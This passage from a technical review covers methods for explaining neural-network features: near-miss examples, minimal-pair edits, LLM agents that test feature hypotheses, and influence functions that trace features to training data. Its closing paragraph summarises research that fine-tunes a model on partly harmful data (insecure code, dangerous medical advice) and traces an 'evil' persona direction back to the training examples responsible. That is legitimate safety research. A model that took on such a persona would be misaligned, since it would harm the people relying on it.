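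Adding the vision-language model's candidates to the vocabulary improved all the methods. Most of this gain came from having more candidates. For CSP, the candidates based on both grids scored only 0.1 to 2.1 points higher than those based on activating images alone.

The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, help to explain these results:

- **Amount removed.** On ResNet-50, the score rises steadily from 28.6 at $\gamma = 0.1$ to 34.4 at $\gamma = 1$. On the TopK features it peaks at 0.9. CSP also weights images by activation, which SemanticLens doesn't do, but the weighting is the same at every $\gamma$ in this range. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the near misses.
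- **Number of pairs.** CSP does best with about 30 or 40 pairs. With 100, it loses 4% of its score on ResNet-50 and 3% on the TopK features, while SemanticLens loses 14% and 12%.
- **Simpler subtraction.** Subtracting the average embedding of the partners from that of the activating images scores only 28.4 on ResNet-50, barely above the 28.2 for SemanticLens. Subtracting the labels' similarity scores instead gives 29.6. The same near misses can thus help a lot or very little, depending on how the method uses them.

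Removing what the images share can also remove part of the right answer. One feature responded to elephants, and the partners showed other animals from the same habitat. CSP suppressed everything to do with animals and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

The problem was worse on photographs of skin lesions, where the activating images and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96. On these images, the researchers measured how well a label predicted the features' activations. With only the eight diagnostic classes as labels, CSP with $\gamma = 1$ had a correlation of 0.12, while SemanticLens had 0.18. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and candidates based on both sets of images, CSP reached 0.25, the best result in that experiment.

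Bouanani and colleagues point out that their scores don't measure whether people find the labels useful. They also expect the approach to extend to text. The prompt would be the easiest part to adapt, since a language model can compare two lists of snippets as readily as two grids of images. Human readers could compare the same lists.

### Testing explanations against similar text

Near misses also make tests of explanations harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), a study of how one dominant direction distorts the evaluation of SAEs, includes a detection test like that of Paulo and colleagues. For each feature, the test used up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones. Delisle and Tan repeated it with up to 50 harder inactive texts, on which a feature with a similar direction was active.

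The score, AUROC, is the probability that the judging model rates a random activating text above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUROC over 100 randomly chosen features in each of four models. Qwen wrote the explanations, and Mistral rated the texts.

| Model | Random inactive text | Harder inactive text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
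| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Across all eight models Delisle and Tan tested, the average score for these features fell from 0.79 to 0.68. It fell from 0.76 to 0.68 when Qwen and Mistral swapped roles. The harder texts gave a lower score in 63 of the study's 64 such comparisons, which include the features with the largest effects on the model and a second type of SAE.

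With random text, explanations of Gemma's features scored 0.08 higher than explanations of GPT-2's, but the difference disappeared with harder text. The explanations of Gemma's features may have identified the right topic more often without being any better at distinguishing a feature from its neighbours. The models that wrote the explanations saw only activating texts, so this test doesn't show how much near misses would have helped them.

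He and colleagues gave people a similar task. Three annotators each read explanations of 50 features and, for each one, chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a similar text on which its activation was zero. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50.

| Source of the explanations | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude | 40.7 |
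| Neuronpedia, GPT | 37.3 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.7 |
| Neuronpedia, default | 31.0 |

With Neuronpedia's default explanations, the annotators got only six more answers right than they would have by guessing. These explanations evidently left out much of what separates activating text from similar text. The three-answer gap between SAEExplainer and Claude could be due to chance, given about 150 judgements for each. He et al. also don't describe how they chose the similar texts, so it is hard to know how close these near misses were.

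The annotators read descriptions rather than examples. Someone who had studied activating snippets alongside near misses might do better or worse on the same questions.

### Learning from plausible wrong answers

Experiments with language models provide some evidence that close negative examples are more informative than distant ones. Hamdan and Yuret trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option whose log-likelihood under the first copy most exceeded its log-likelihood under the second.

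The wrong answers came from three places. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible wrong answer was "salt water", one of the options for that question. An irrelevant one was "reduce the energy requirements", from another science question, and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano", from a different test. Training on plausible wrong answers worked best, raising accuracy to 81%. Even unrelated answers raised it to about 70%, from 66% for the copy trained only on correct answers.

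The increase came early in training. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers usually added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that the model could have learned much science from so few wrong answers. They think the information was already in the model, and that it learned to separate correct answers from ones that only sound right.

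This result only partly applies to someone studying a feature. Mistral probably already knew the answer, whereas a reader doesn't, and reading examples in a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights. The plausible wrong answers also closely resembled the wrong options in the final test, so the second copy may partly have learned what such options look like. The result supports choosing near misses over random inactive text when the reader will later face similar text, but it gives no reason to expect a few near misses to help a person more than additional activating snippets.

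### Features that respond to an absence

A near miss may fail to activate a feature because it lacks something, like the arch without a supported top brick, or because it contains something that suppresses the feature. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an input lowers the unit's activation.

A network can make a feature respond to a word except in certain contexts by using one positive and one negative connection. Suppose that the "shell" feature gets +6 from a unit that detects the word and −8 from a unit that detects finance. An ordinary sentence containing "shell" gives the feature a value of 6. A sentence about a shell company gives −2, which the SAE's activation function turns into 0. A recipe without the word also gives 0.

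The top-activating examples would all contain "shell" and none would be about finance, but a reader would have no reason to notice that finance was missing, because thousands of other topics would be missing too. The shell company sentence would show that the word doesn't always activate the feature, but not why. The feature might activate only in settings such as computing or the seaside, or finance might suppress it. If a neutral sentence such as "She wrote the word 'shell' on the board" activates the feature, then it doesn't require a special setting, and suppression by finance is more likely.

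Hesse and colleagues looked for this kind of suppression in image classifiers. For each unit in a network's last layer before classification, they took the 100 images with the highest activations and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 when the patch came from the images that activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, the three averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the average fell less, from −0.14 to −0.24, and random patches alone lowered it by 0.04. Random patches had little effect in the first two networks, so the large drops there are good evidence of suppression.

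Several units that were important for recognising one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed. One unit responded to Border Collies and was suppressed by Leonbergers. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this helps with fine distinctions, but they present only a few cases.

A model can stay biased if researchers overlook its reliance on something being absent. In another experiment, every benign skin lesion in the training images had a coloured patch beside it, and no malignant one did. The researchers trained a model not to use the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. But the model still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, so when they put patches on malignant lesions, it classified only 17% of them correctly. When they also penalised the model for using a missing patch as evidence, it classified 43% correctly.

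To find what suppresses a unit, Hesse and colleagues look for inputs with the lowest values before the activation function is applied. After it, suppressed and irrelevant inputs both have a value of zero. For an SAE feature, a program could rank text by the value that the SAE calculates before setting low values to zero. The lowest-ranked snippets would suggest what suppresses the feature. (Whether people can use minimally activating images is a question for experiments with readers.)

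These snippets may be very different from the activating ones, so they aren't necessarily near misses. The most useful example would combine both parts, as the shell company sentence does. A program could search for the key token and sort the results by the values they had before zeroing, lowest first.

### When a near miss misleads

Winston's program could learn from a near miss because its teacher had changed only one thing. Sentences from a corpus usually differ in several ways. For example, "The script runs in any Python interpreter" differs from snippet 2, "The script runs in any POSIX shell", in two words. A reader who suspects that the feature responds to POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, would take this near miss as confirmation, although the absence of "shell" could also explain why the feature doesn't activate.

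A second pair can resolve the ambiguity. "Open a terminal and type the following command" differs from snippet 1 only in having "terminal" instead of "shell". The only difference the two pairs share is the missing word "shell". A dashboard should therefore print each near miss directly below the activating snippet it resembles, with the differing words marked. A search could also favour candidates with fewer changed words over those that are only close in meaning. If the corpus contains no close match, someone can edit an activating snippet instead.

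A near miss can also mislead because the feature only just failed to activate. Delisle and Tan's SAEs keep at most the 64 largest positive values for each token and set the rest to zero. Suppose the "shell" feature has a value of 3.0 on one token in each of two sentences. If the 64th largest value for that token is 2.5 in the first sentence and 3.2 in the second, the feature is active only in the first, for a reason unrelated to shells.

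This may have affected some of the harder texts in Delisle and Tan's test. A feature with a similar direction was active on all of them, and it could have taken one of the 64 places from the feature being tested. Part of the drop in scores may come from texts that fit a correct explanation but on which the feature narrowly missed a place. Their results don't show how often this happened.

The feature was inactive on such a snippet, but a reader who tries to work out which word made the difference will probably reach a false conclusion. Choosing near misses whose value before zeroing is well below the cut-off avoids this problem. In the shell company example, that value was −2, so the reader would be right to look for a reason in the sentence.

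## Editing inputs to find a feature's boundary

A corpus rarely contains two sentences that differ only in the word a researcher wants to test, but the researcher can write such a pair, called a minimal pair. They take a snippet that activates the feature, change one element and run both versions through the network. The network always gives the same activation for the same text, so any difference in activation comes from the edit. Counterfactual explanations of classifiers in explainable AI use the same kind of edit.

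### The objective for a classifier

Suppose that a program rejects an application for a two-year loan of 5,000 dollars. A counterfactual explanation might be that it would have approved 4,500 dollars over one year. Delaney and colleagues, who give this example, credit Wachter and colleagues (2017) with the method that many later ones extend. For an input $x$, it looks for the edited input $x'$ that minimises

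$$\big(b_t(x') - p_t\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert x - x'\rVert_1$$

Here $b_t(x')$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the desired outcome $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability the user wants it to assign. The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes, which favours edits that leave most of the input unchanged. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much closeness counts.

A counterfactual must be valid, meaning that it changes the model's prediction, and it should be close to the original input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measures both. Validity is the share of edited inputs that change the model's decision when it is run on them afresh. Closeness is measured by the excess distance, $d(x,x') - d(x,x^*)$, where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the edited input, and $x^*$ is the nearest input that would have changed the decision.

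A valid edit that is very close to the original can still be useless. Some image classifiers produce a different output after changes to a few pixels that no person would notice. Many methods therefore require plausibility, which means the edited input should look like real data. One method that Delaney and colleagues describe penalizes edited images that an autoencoder trained on real images reconstructs badly, and also penalizes distance from a prototype of the target class. Other methods add a diversity term so that counterfactuals for the same input differ from one another.

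### The objective for a feature

For a feature, the target is an activation $\tau$ instead of a class. The objective becomes

$$\left(\frac{a(x')-\tau}{a(x)-\tau}\right)^2 + \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

where $d(x,x')$ is the number of changed words. The first term is 1 if the edit has no effect and 0 if it reaches the target, whatever scale the feature's activations have. To look for a drop, one starts from an activating snippet and sets $\tau$ to 0. To look for a rise, one starts from an inactive text and sets $\tau$ to a typical active value.

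Wachter's method adjusts the input in small steps, which doesn't work for words. Mayne and colleagues describe the usual approach for text, in which an algorithm replaces keywords (for example, "terrible" with "great" in a film review) and tests each version.

A rejected applicant mostly wants the smallest change that works, but someone explaining a feature also learns from changes that have no effect, as Winston's program did from the arch with a wedge on top. The most useful edits are those for which rival hypotheses predict different activations. The procedure for text is then:

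1. Take an activating snippet and run it by itself, so that the baseline doesn't depend on text the edited version will lack.
2. Write down the hypotheses that fit the examples seen so far.
3. For each hypothesis, change the one element that should matter if it is true, and leave the rest alone.
4. Run each version and record the highest activation and the token where it occurs.
5. Repeat the edits on a second snippet for any hypothesis that survives.

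### Four edits to a "shell" snippet

Snippet 2 of the "shell" feature, "The script runs in any POSIX shell", has an activation of 9.5. From this snippet alone, someone might think the feature responds to the word "shell", to computing, to POSIX in particular, or to nouns that follow "runs in any". The edits and activations in this table are invented.

| Element changed | Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|---|
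| None | The script runs in any POSIX shell. | 9.5 |
| Word | The script runs in any POSIX environment. | 0 |
| POSIX | The script runs in any modern shell. | 9.2 |
| Syntax | Any POSIX shell runs the script. | 9.0 |
| Topic | The crab lives in any empty shell. | 5.8 |

Replacing "shell" stops the activation even though the topic, the acronym and the sentence pattern stay the same, so none of those is enough by itself. The next two edits show that the feature activates without "POSIX" and without the original word order. In the last sentence, "shell" still activates the feature outside computing, but about 39% less strongly. The best description is therefore "the word 'shell', most strongly in computing".

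With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first edit scores 0.10 on the objective and the crab sentence scores 0.37 + 0.30 = 0.67. An algorithm that only minimised the objective would return only the first edit, so readers wouldn't learn that the topic also contributes.

In a model that processes text from left to right, an edit can affect the activation at a word only if it changes that word or something before it. A researcher might test the role of the topic by changing snippet 1 to "Open a shell and look for a pearl." The model has processed only "Open a shell" when it reaches "shell", so the activation there would stay the same whatever the feature responds to. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the topic has no effect.

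Edits also test only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. None of these four edits would reveal that the feature is inactive on "He hid the money in a shell company", which is easier to discover by searching a corpus for look-alikes. Editing can then help explain why the feature is inactive there. In a left-to-right model, "company" can't affect the activation at "shell" because it comes later, so the cause must lie in the earlier words. Changing "money" to "pearl" would be a good next test.

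### Agents that write and run the tests

Several research groups now use language models to write and interpret such tests. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 read a feature's top ten examples from Neuronpedia and write four hypotheses, including at least one about text that should not activate the feature. GPT-5 writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the system measures the feature's activation on it. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and writes another test to find out why the prediction failed. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

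Testing new inputs can narrow an explanation based on top examples. For one feature in Qwen3-4b, the initial explanation was that it responds to English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". For another feature, which responds to locks in multithreaded code, SAGE confirmed activation on Python, C++ and Java constructs but found none on "He turned the lock on the door."

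Han and colleagues compared SAGE with explanations that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass from top examples, using ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a language model from the explanation, that reach at least half of the highest activation among the top examples. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between the real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation, for each token of held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. The table shows averages over the four layers.

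| Model | Generative, single pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, single pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Generative accuracy nearly doubled, but this score favours SAGE, which accepts a hypothesis when text written from it strongly activates the feature. The score also doesn't penalise narrow explanations. For the "shell" feature, "command-line shells" would get a perfect score, since every sentence written from it would activate the feature. Predictive accuracy, which is closer to what a dashboard reader needs, rose by only 0.07. In a separate test, starting with fifteen hypotheses instead of five raised predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 to 0.667.

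SAGE writes new sentences instead of editing one snippet, so a test sentence can differ from the activating examples in many ways at once. Such a test can show that an explanation is wrong but not which element caused the failure.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use a more structured set of tests. Their system, InterpAgent, writes 24 cases for each evaluation, divided into positive, negative, edge and adversarial ones. For the hypothesis that the "shell" feature responds to command-line shells, the cases might look like this:

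| Kind of case | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Positive | She opened a new shell on the server. |
| Negative | The bakery opens at six. |
| Edge | The program has a graphical shell. |
| Adversarial | The programmer found a pink shell. |

The adversarial case would weaken the hypothesis most, because it mentions a programmer but uses the word in another sense, and the feature would probably still activate.

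The system ranks each explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing scores and the difference in activation between positive and negative cases. It then revises the explanation up to four times, based on the measures where it did worst. With GPT-4o-mini, the process took about three minutes and cost 0.6 cents per feature, roughly 34 times the cost of a single explanation from top examples.

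Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that one of the revised explanations ranked above the original 64% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because four revisions compete with one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance, or less often if the revisions were so similar that they tended to score alike. With GPT-4o-mini, the original ranked first more often than any single revision did. On 1,500 features in one layer, it ranked first for 39%, and the most successful revision ranked first for 18%.

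The scores can also depend heavily on which test sentences the system writes. For one feature, two revised explanations both described informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, in nearly the same words. The positive cases activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than the controls in one explanation's tests, but 0.7 standard deviations less in the other's. The difference probably came from the test sentences. Testing every explanation on one shared pool, including the sentences written for the other explanations, would make the comparison fairer.

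### How well agents read their own results

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the reverse task. Each agent received a concept, such as the Portuguese language, and had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It could write its own test texts and see the activations. The agents didn't write explanations, so the benchmark can't show that such tests lead to better descriptions than top examples do, but its records show in detail how agents design tests and interpret the results.

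The designs were often good. Kimi K3 wrote an ordinary Portuguese sentence about going to the market, translated it into English and Spanish to change the language but keep the meaning, and added an English sentence about Portugal to test the topic without the language. Its chosen feature had an activation of 26.3 on the Portuguese sentence, 1.8 on the Spanish one and zero on both English ones. In a search for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about real cats. It then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which gave 44.0 and 24.5, and correctly rejected the candidate because the feature responded to the letters "cat".

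The agents were less reliable at drawing conclusions. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a similar set of translations but submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature about clinical symptoms, included a patient history without symptoms as a control. The candidate feature reached 70.3 on this text, but the agent dismissed this activation as negligible and submitted the feature.

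These mistakes are easy to prevent if the agent states the expected result of each test beforehand and an ordinary program then checks the numbers and rejects any candidate that fails. Writing more tests didn't guarantee better results. Kimi K3 averaged 39 different texts per task and had the highest overall score of the ten agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 and came seventh.

Some features that looked good on an agent's own texts also failed on texts that Tan and colleagues had held out. In the Portuguese task, three of the agents chose features that were inactive on a natural Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. Anyone who explains a feature with edited text should also check the conclusion on sentences from a corpus.

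### When one edit changes several things

The crab sentence in the "shell" example changes the topic, but it also makes the subject an animal and removes an acronym. Either of these could have lowered the activation. "The pearl fits in any large shell" isn't about computing either, but has no animal in it. If its activation is also close to 5.8, the animal probably didn't cause the drop. To rule out the missing acronym, one could compare "The crab lives in any empty shell" with a crab sentence that contains an acronym.

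Longer texts make the problem much worse. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. GPT-4.1 described an extreme form of each subject and its exact opposite, then wrote a story for each description. The benchmark averages every feature's activation over each story and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The largest difference after rescaling is the SAE's contrastive score for that pair. A second score measures how far the most unusual feature departs from its average over all the stories. The benchmark adds the two scores and subtracts a quarter of a measure of the SAE's sparsity.

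Gulko and colleagues compared the results with interpretability scores from SAEBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Across 48 SAEs, the rank correlation was 0.71, and the two benchmarks agreed on the better SAE in 77% of pairs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. The researchers chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these SAEs, so agreement on new ones might be a little lower.

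The benchmark may take little compute to compare whole SAEs, but it reveals little about individual features. Although the paper describes the stories as differing only in one targeted attribute, its example pairs a powerful machine at the centre of a data metropolis with a useless device in a dusty corner. A feature could separate these stories because it responds to computing power, failure, loneliness or dust. The score is the largest difference from any feature, so it would count all of these equally. To find out what one feature responds to, someone would still have to edit one of the stories a few words at a time.

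### When an edit produces unnatural text

Smaller edits can produce sentences that nobody would write. "The crab lives in any POSIX shell" is closer to the original snippet than the crab sentence in the table, but the activation measured on it may not resemble the feature's behaviour on text that people do write. Delaney and colleagues cite research which found that, in some domains, 30% of the counterfactuals from methods that search for small changes could fall outside the distribution of real data.

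Retrieving an existing example avoids this problem, but the example differs more from the original. To check edited text, a researcher could use the language model under study to compare the probabilities of the original and edited versions, and discard edits that make the text far less likely. An unusual edit may still be worth keeping if it is the only way to separate two hypotheses, but it should be labeled on the page.

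### When language models choose the edits

A language model can write fluent edits, but it may be a poor judge of how large they need to be. Mayne and colleagues tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, on simple tables. In one task, a model used a person's age and education to predict whether their income exceeded $50,000. The researchers collected its predictions for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. They then asked the model to edit each input to reverse its prediction. Two similar tasks used house prices and heart disease.

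When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always changed the prediction, but with much larger edits than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, but they exceeded the smallest valid edit by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the dataset's full span in the three tasks. When asked to make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest possible house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time.

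When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. In the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found an exact minimum in 15% of cases, compared with 3% without the request. Weak arithmetic can't fully explain this, since o3 picked the nearest of four points correctly every time in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer to the edited input. Asking it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

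These models were explaining their own decisions about tables, and newer ones may do better. A model that edits text to test a feature has a different task, but it also has to guess how much to change if it can't see the activation. A program can remove the guesswork by measuring the activation. It can prompt the model for a large edit that clearly switches the feature off, then restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the feature inactive. When no more words can be restored, every remaining change is needed to keep the feature off. A five-word edit needs at most 15 runs, which take very little compute. The result may not be the smallest possible edit, and it still needs the check for unnatural text.

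### How people edit

People don't seem to look for the smallest edit either. In the image-editing study by Delaney and colleagues described earlier, participants made larger changes than necessary, which brought the images closer to typical members of the correct class. Forty-two people edited handwritten digits, and five took part in a pilot with doodles. Four algorithms, including Wachter's, edited the same images.

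Wachter's method searches for an image just past the point where the label changes. But someone correcting a 5 that the classifier labeled a 3 wants the result to look like a 5, even if a smaller change would be enough to change the label.

This preference carries over only partly to features. The digit was edited towards a definite class, but the text on which a feature is inactive has no typical example. For a minimal pair, a small edit is better because it isolates the cause. A larger edit is useful when the text across the boundary belongs to a clear category, as when "terminal" replaces "shell". The participants were also producing explanations rather than learning from them, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of edit would teach a reader more.

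There is little evidence on that question. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which 36 tested them with users. Some of the tests they review were encouraging. In one, which used a simulated app that gave drink-driving advice, people who saw counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions better than those who saw causal explanations or no explanation. But in another, about advice on insulin, counterfactuals didn't improve predictions.

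The largest study in their review, by Cai and colleagues, had 1,150 people draw objects for a classifier to recognise. When it failed, showing some participants similar drawings of the same object improved their understanding, but showing similar drawings of other objects did not. Cai and colleagues thought these might have surprised people, while Delaney and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen too many at once, since the drawings could come from three different classes. If so, a dashboard would do better to show one minimal pair at a time, with the changed words marked, than to list a dozen edits together.

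## Tracing a feature to the training examples that shaped it

By editing sentences, a researcher can show that the "shell" feature responds to a word, and more strongly in computing contexts, but not how the feature came to respond that way. That requires identifying the training examples that shaped it. A list of top-activating examples doesn't identify them, even if the list is drawn from the training data.

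### Why activating and influential examples differ

A training example is influential if removing it or giving it more weight during training would noticeably change the feature, whether or not the example activates the feature in the finished network. A sentence written after training can't have influenced the feature, even if it activates it.

Suppose the training data contained thousands of copies of "Open a shell and type the following command." After the first few hundred, the model would predict the sentence almost perfectly, so removing any one copy would hardly change the model, even though the sentence has the highest activation on the page. Suppose also that, early in training, the feature was active on "He hid the money in a shell company" and led the model to predict the wrong next word. Training on this second sentence would then have taught the model to keep the feature inactive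 in financial text. The sentence would have shaped the feature but would never appear among its activating examples.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a similar mismatch in image classifiers. They trained two classifiers on photographs of dogs and fish, then looked for the training images that most helped each one recognise a particular fish. For the classifier that compared raw pixels, these were mostly images of similar-looking fish. The other classifier was built on a neural network, and some of its most helpful images were of dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish.

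### How influence functions work

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on training example $z$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training on $n$ examples finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss, $R(\theta)$. At the minimum, the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero.
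2. Give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters move by some amount $\Delta$, to where $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$.
3. For a small move, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta)$ is about $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves in each direction. Solving for the move gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
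4. Any quantity $f(\theta)$ that depends smoothly on the parameters changes by about $\nabla f^{\top}\Delta$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on $f$.

Koh and Liang used the loss on a test example as $f$. To explain a unit, one can use its average activation $\bar a$ on a fixed set of probe inputs instead:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_\theta \bar a^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

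If the influence is positive, putting more weight on $z$ would raise the unit's activation on the probe inputs. Removing $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it would lower the activation by about $\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the estimate is. Let the training examples be the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best parameter is their average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For the example 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the parameter by 1, to 2. The parameter actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, so the formula underestimates the change by a third. With 1,000 examples, the underestimate would be only 0.1%.

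The last factor in the formula, the gradient of the loss, is small for examples that the model already predicts well, which is why the repeated command-line sentence has so little influence. The inverse Hessian takes the other training examples into account. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same gradient moves the parameters only a hundredth as far in the sharply curved direction, because moving further would raise the loss on the other examples.

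The probe inputs have to be chosen as carefully as any other set of examples. If someone used the top five "shell" snippets, the formula would find the training examples that strengthened the response to command lines but might miss those that produced the response to artillery.

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the Hessian has about 69 billion entries, far too many to invert directly. A method called EK-FAC makes the calculation practical by treating the layer's inputs as independent of the gradients at its outputs, which allows two much smaller tables to replace the Hessian. One records how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients. Together they have about 524,000 entries, and a program can invert each separately. The independence assumption gives reasonable directions of curvature but often the wrong amounts, so EK-FAC keeps the directions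 and re-estimates the amounts from the gradients of individual training examples.

### Tracing attention heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied influence functions to attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It studied induction heads, which continue repeated text by making B more likely after "A B … A", and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

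An attention head outputs a list of numbers, so the researchers had to summarise its behaviour as a single number. For induction heads, they repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much the head directly raised the model's score for the correct next token. For previous-token heads, they measured the average share of attention on the preceding token. They considered only changes to the head's own weights, which saves a lot of computation but ignores training examples that affect the head by changing earlier parts of the model.

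Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sample from the period when each attention head was forming. For the smallest model's induction head, this period covered 1,024,000 samples. They selected the 100,000 with the highest influence and retrained the model, once ignoring the gradients of these samples and once inserting extra copies of them.

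In all four models, ignoring the influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. As a stricter control for induction heads, the researchers added text that matched the influential samples in its repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy (a measure of unpredictability) and domain. The influential samples still had the largest effect, so repetition alone did not explain their influence.

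Many of the samples would mean little to a reader. They include XML files full of encoded colour settings, database rows and the string "Aczg" repeated over and over. All of them contain long-range repetition, which makes sense for an induction head, but few people would work out the head's function from them.

The influential samples also affected when a head formed more than whether it formed. The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, but the induction head kept developing when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in part of the training run. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores. Labeling such samples "the examples that created this unit" would therefore be wrong.

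A summary of the samples may be more useful than the samples themselves. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the 2,000 most influential samples from the smallest Pythia model. It extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs that generated new text from them. Adding this text raised the induction score, which measures attention to the matching position in repeated text, in all four models:

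| Model | Synthetic samples added | Score with ordinary training | Score with added samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The patterns evidently preserved much of what made the original samples influential. A dashboard could describe a few of these patterns and link to the raw text.

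There is much less evidence for SAE features. Chen and colleagues show the training samples ranked most influential for two features of Pythia-70M. One feature responds to LaTeX, and its influential samples contain LaTeX. The other responds to line breaks and formatting, and its samples contain many line breaks. In these cases, a reader would apparently learn much the same from the influential samples as from the samples that activate the feature. The researchers didn't retrain the model to test whether the influential samples had shaped these features.

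### When activation is a good substitute for influence

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) calculate each training example's influence on the activation along a direction in a layer, such as an SAE feature's direction. This activation is $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x)$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$. They also derive two scores that take less computation by replacing the Hessian and other parts of the formula with simpler terms. The table gives the time each method took on 1,000 training examples, excluding the time Concept Influence needs to prepare the inverse Hessian.

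| Method | What it calculates for a training example | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | Full influence on the activation along $\mathbf{v}$ | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | Activation on the example's response minus activation on the model's own response to the same prompt | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activation on the example | 57 |

Vector Filter ranks training examples by activation, as a dashboard does, so its successes and failures suggest when activating examples can substitute for influential ones.

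Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to school maths problems. The direction $\mathbf{v}$ represented an "evil" persona. They ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the model and used another language model to rate how evil the retrained model's answers were.

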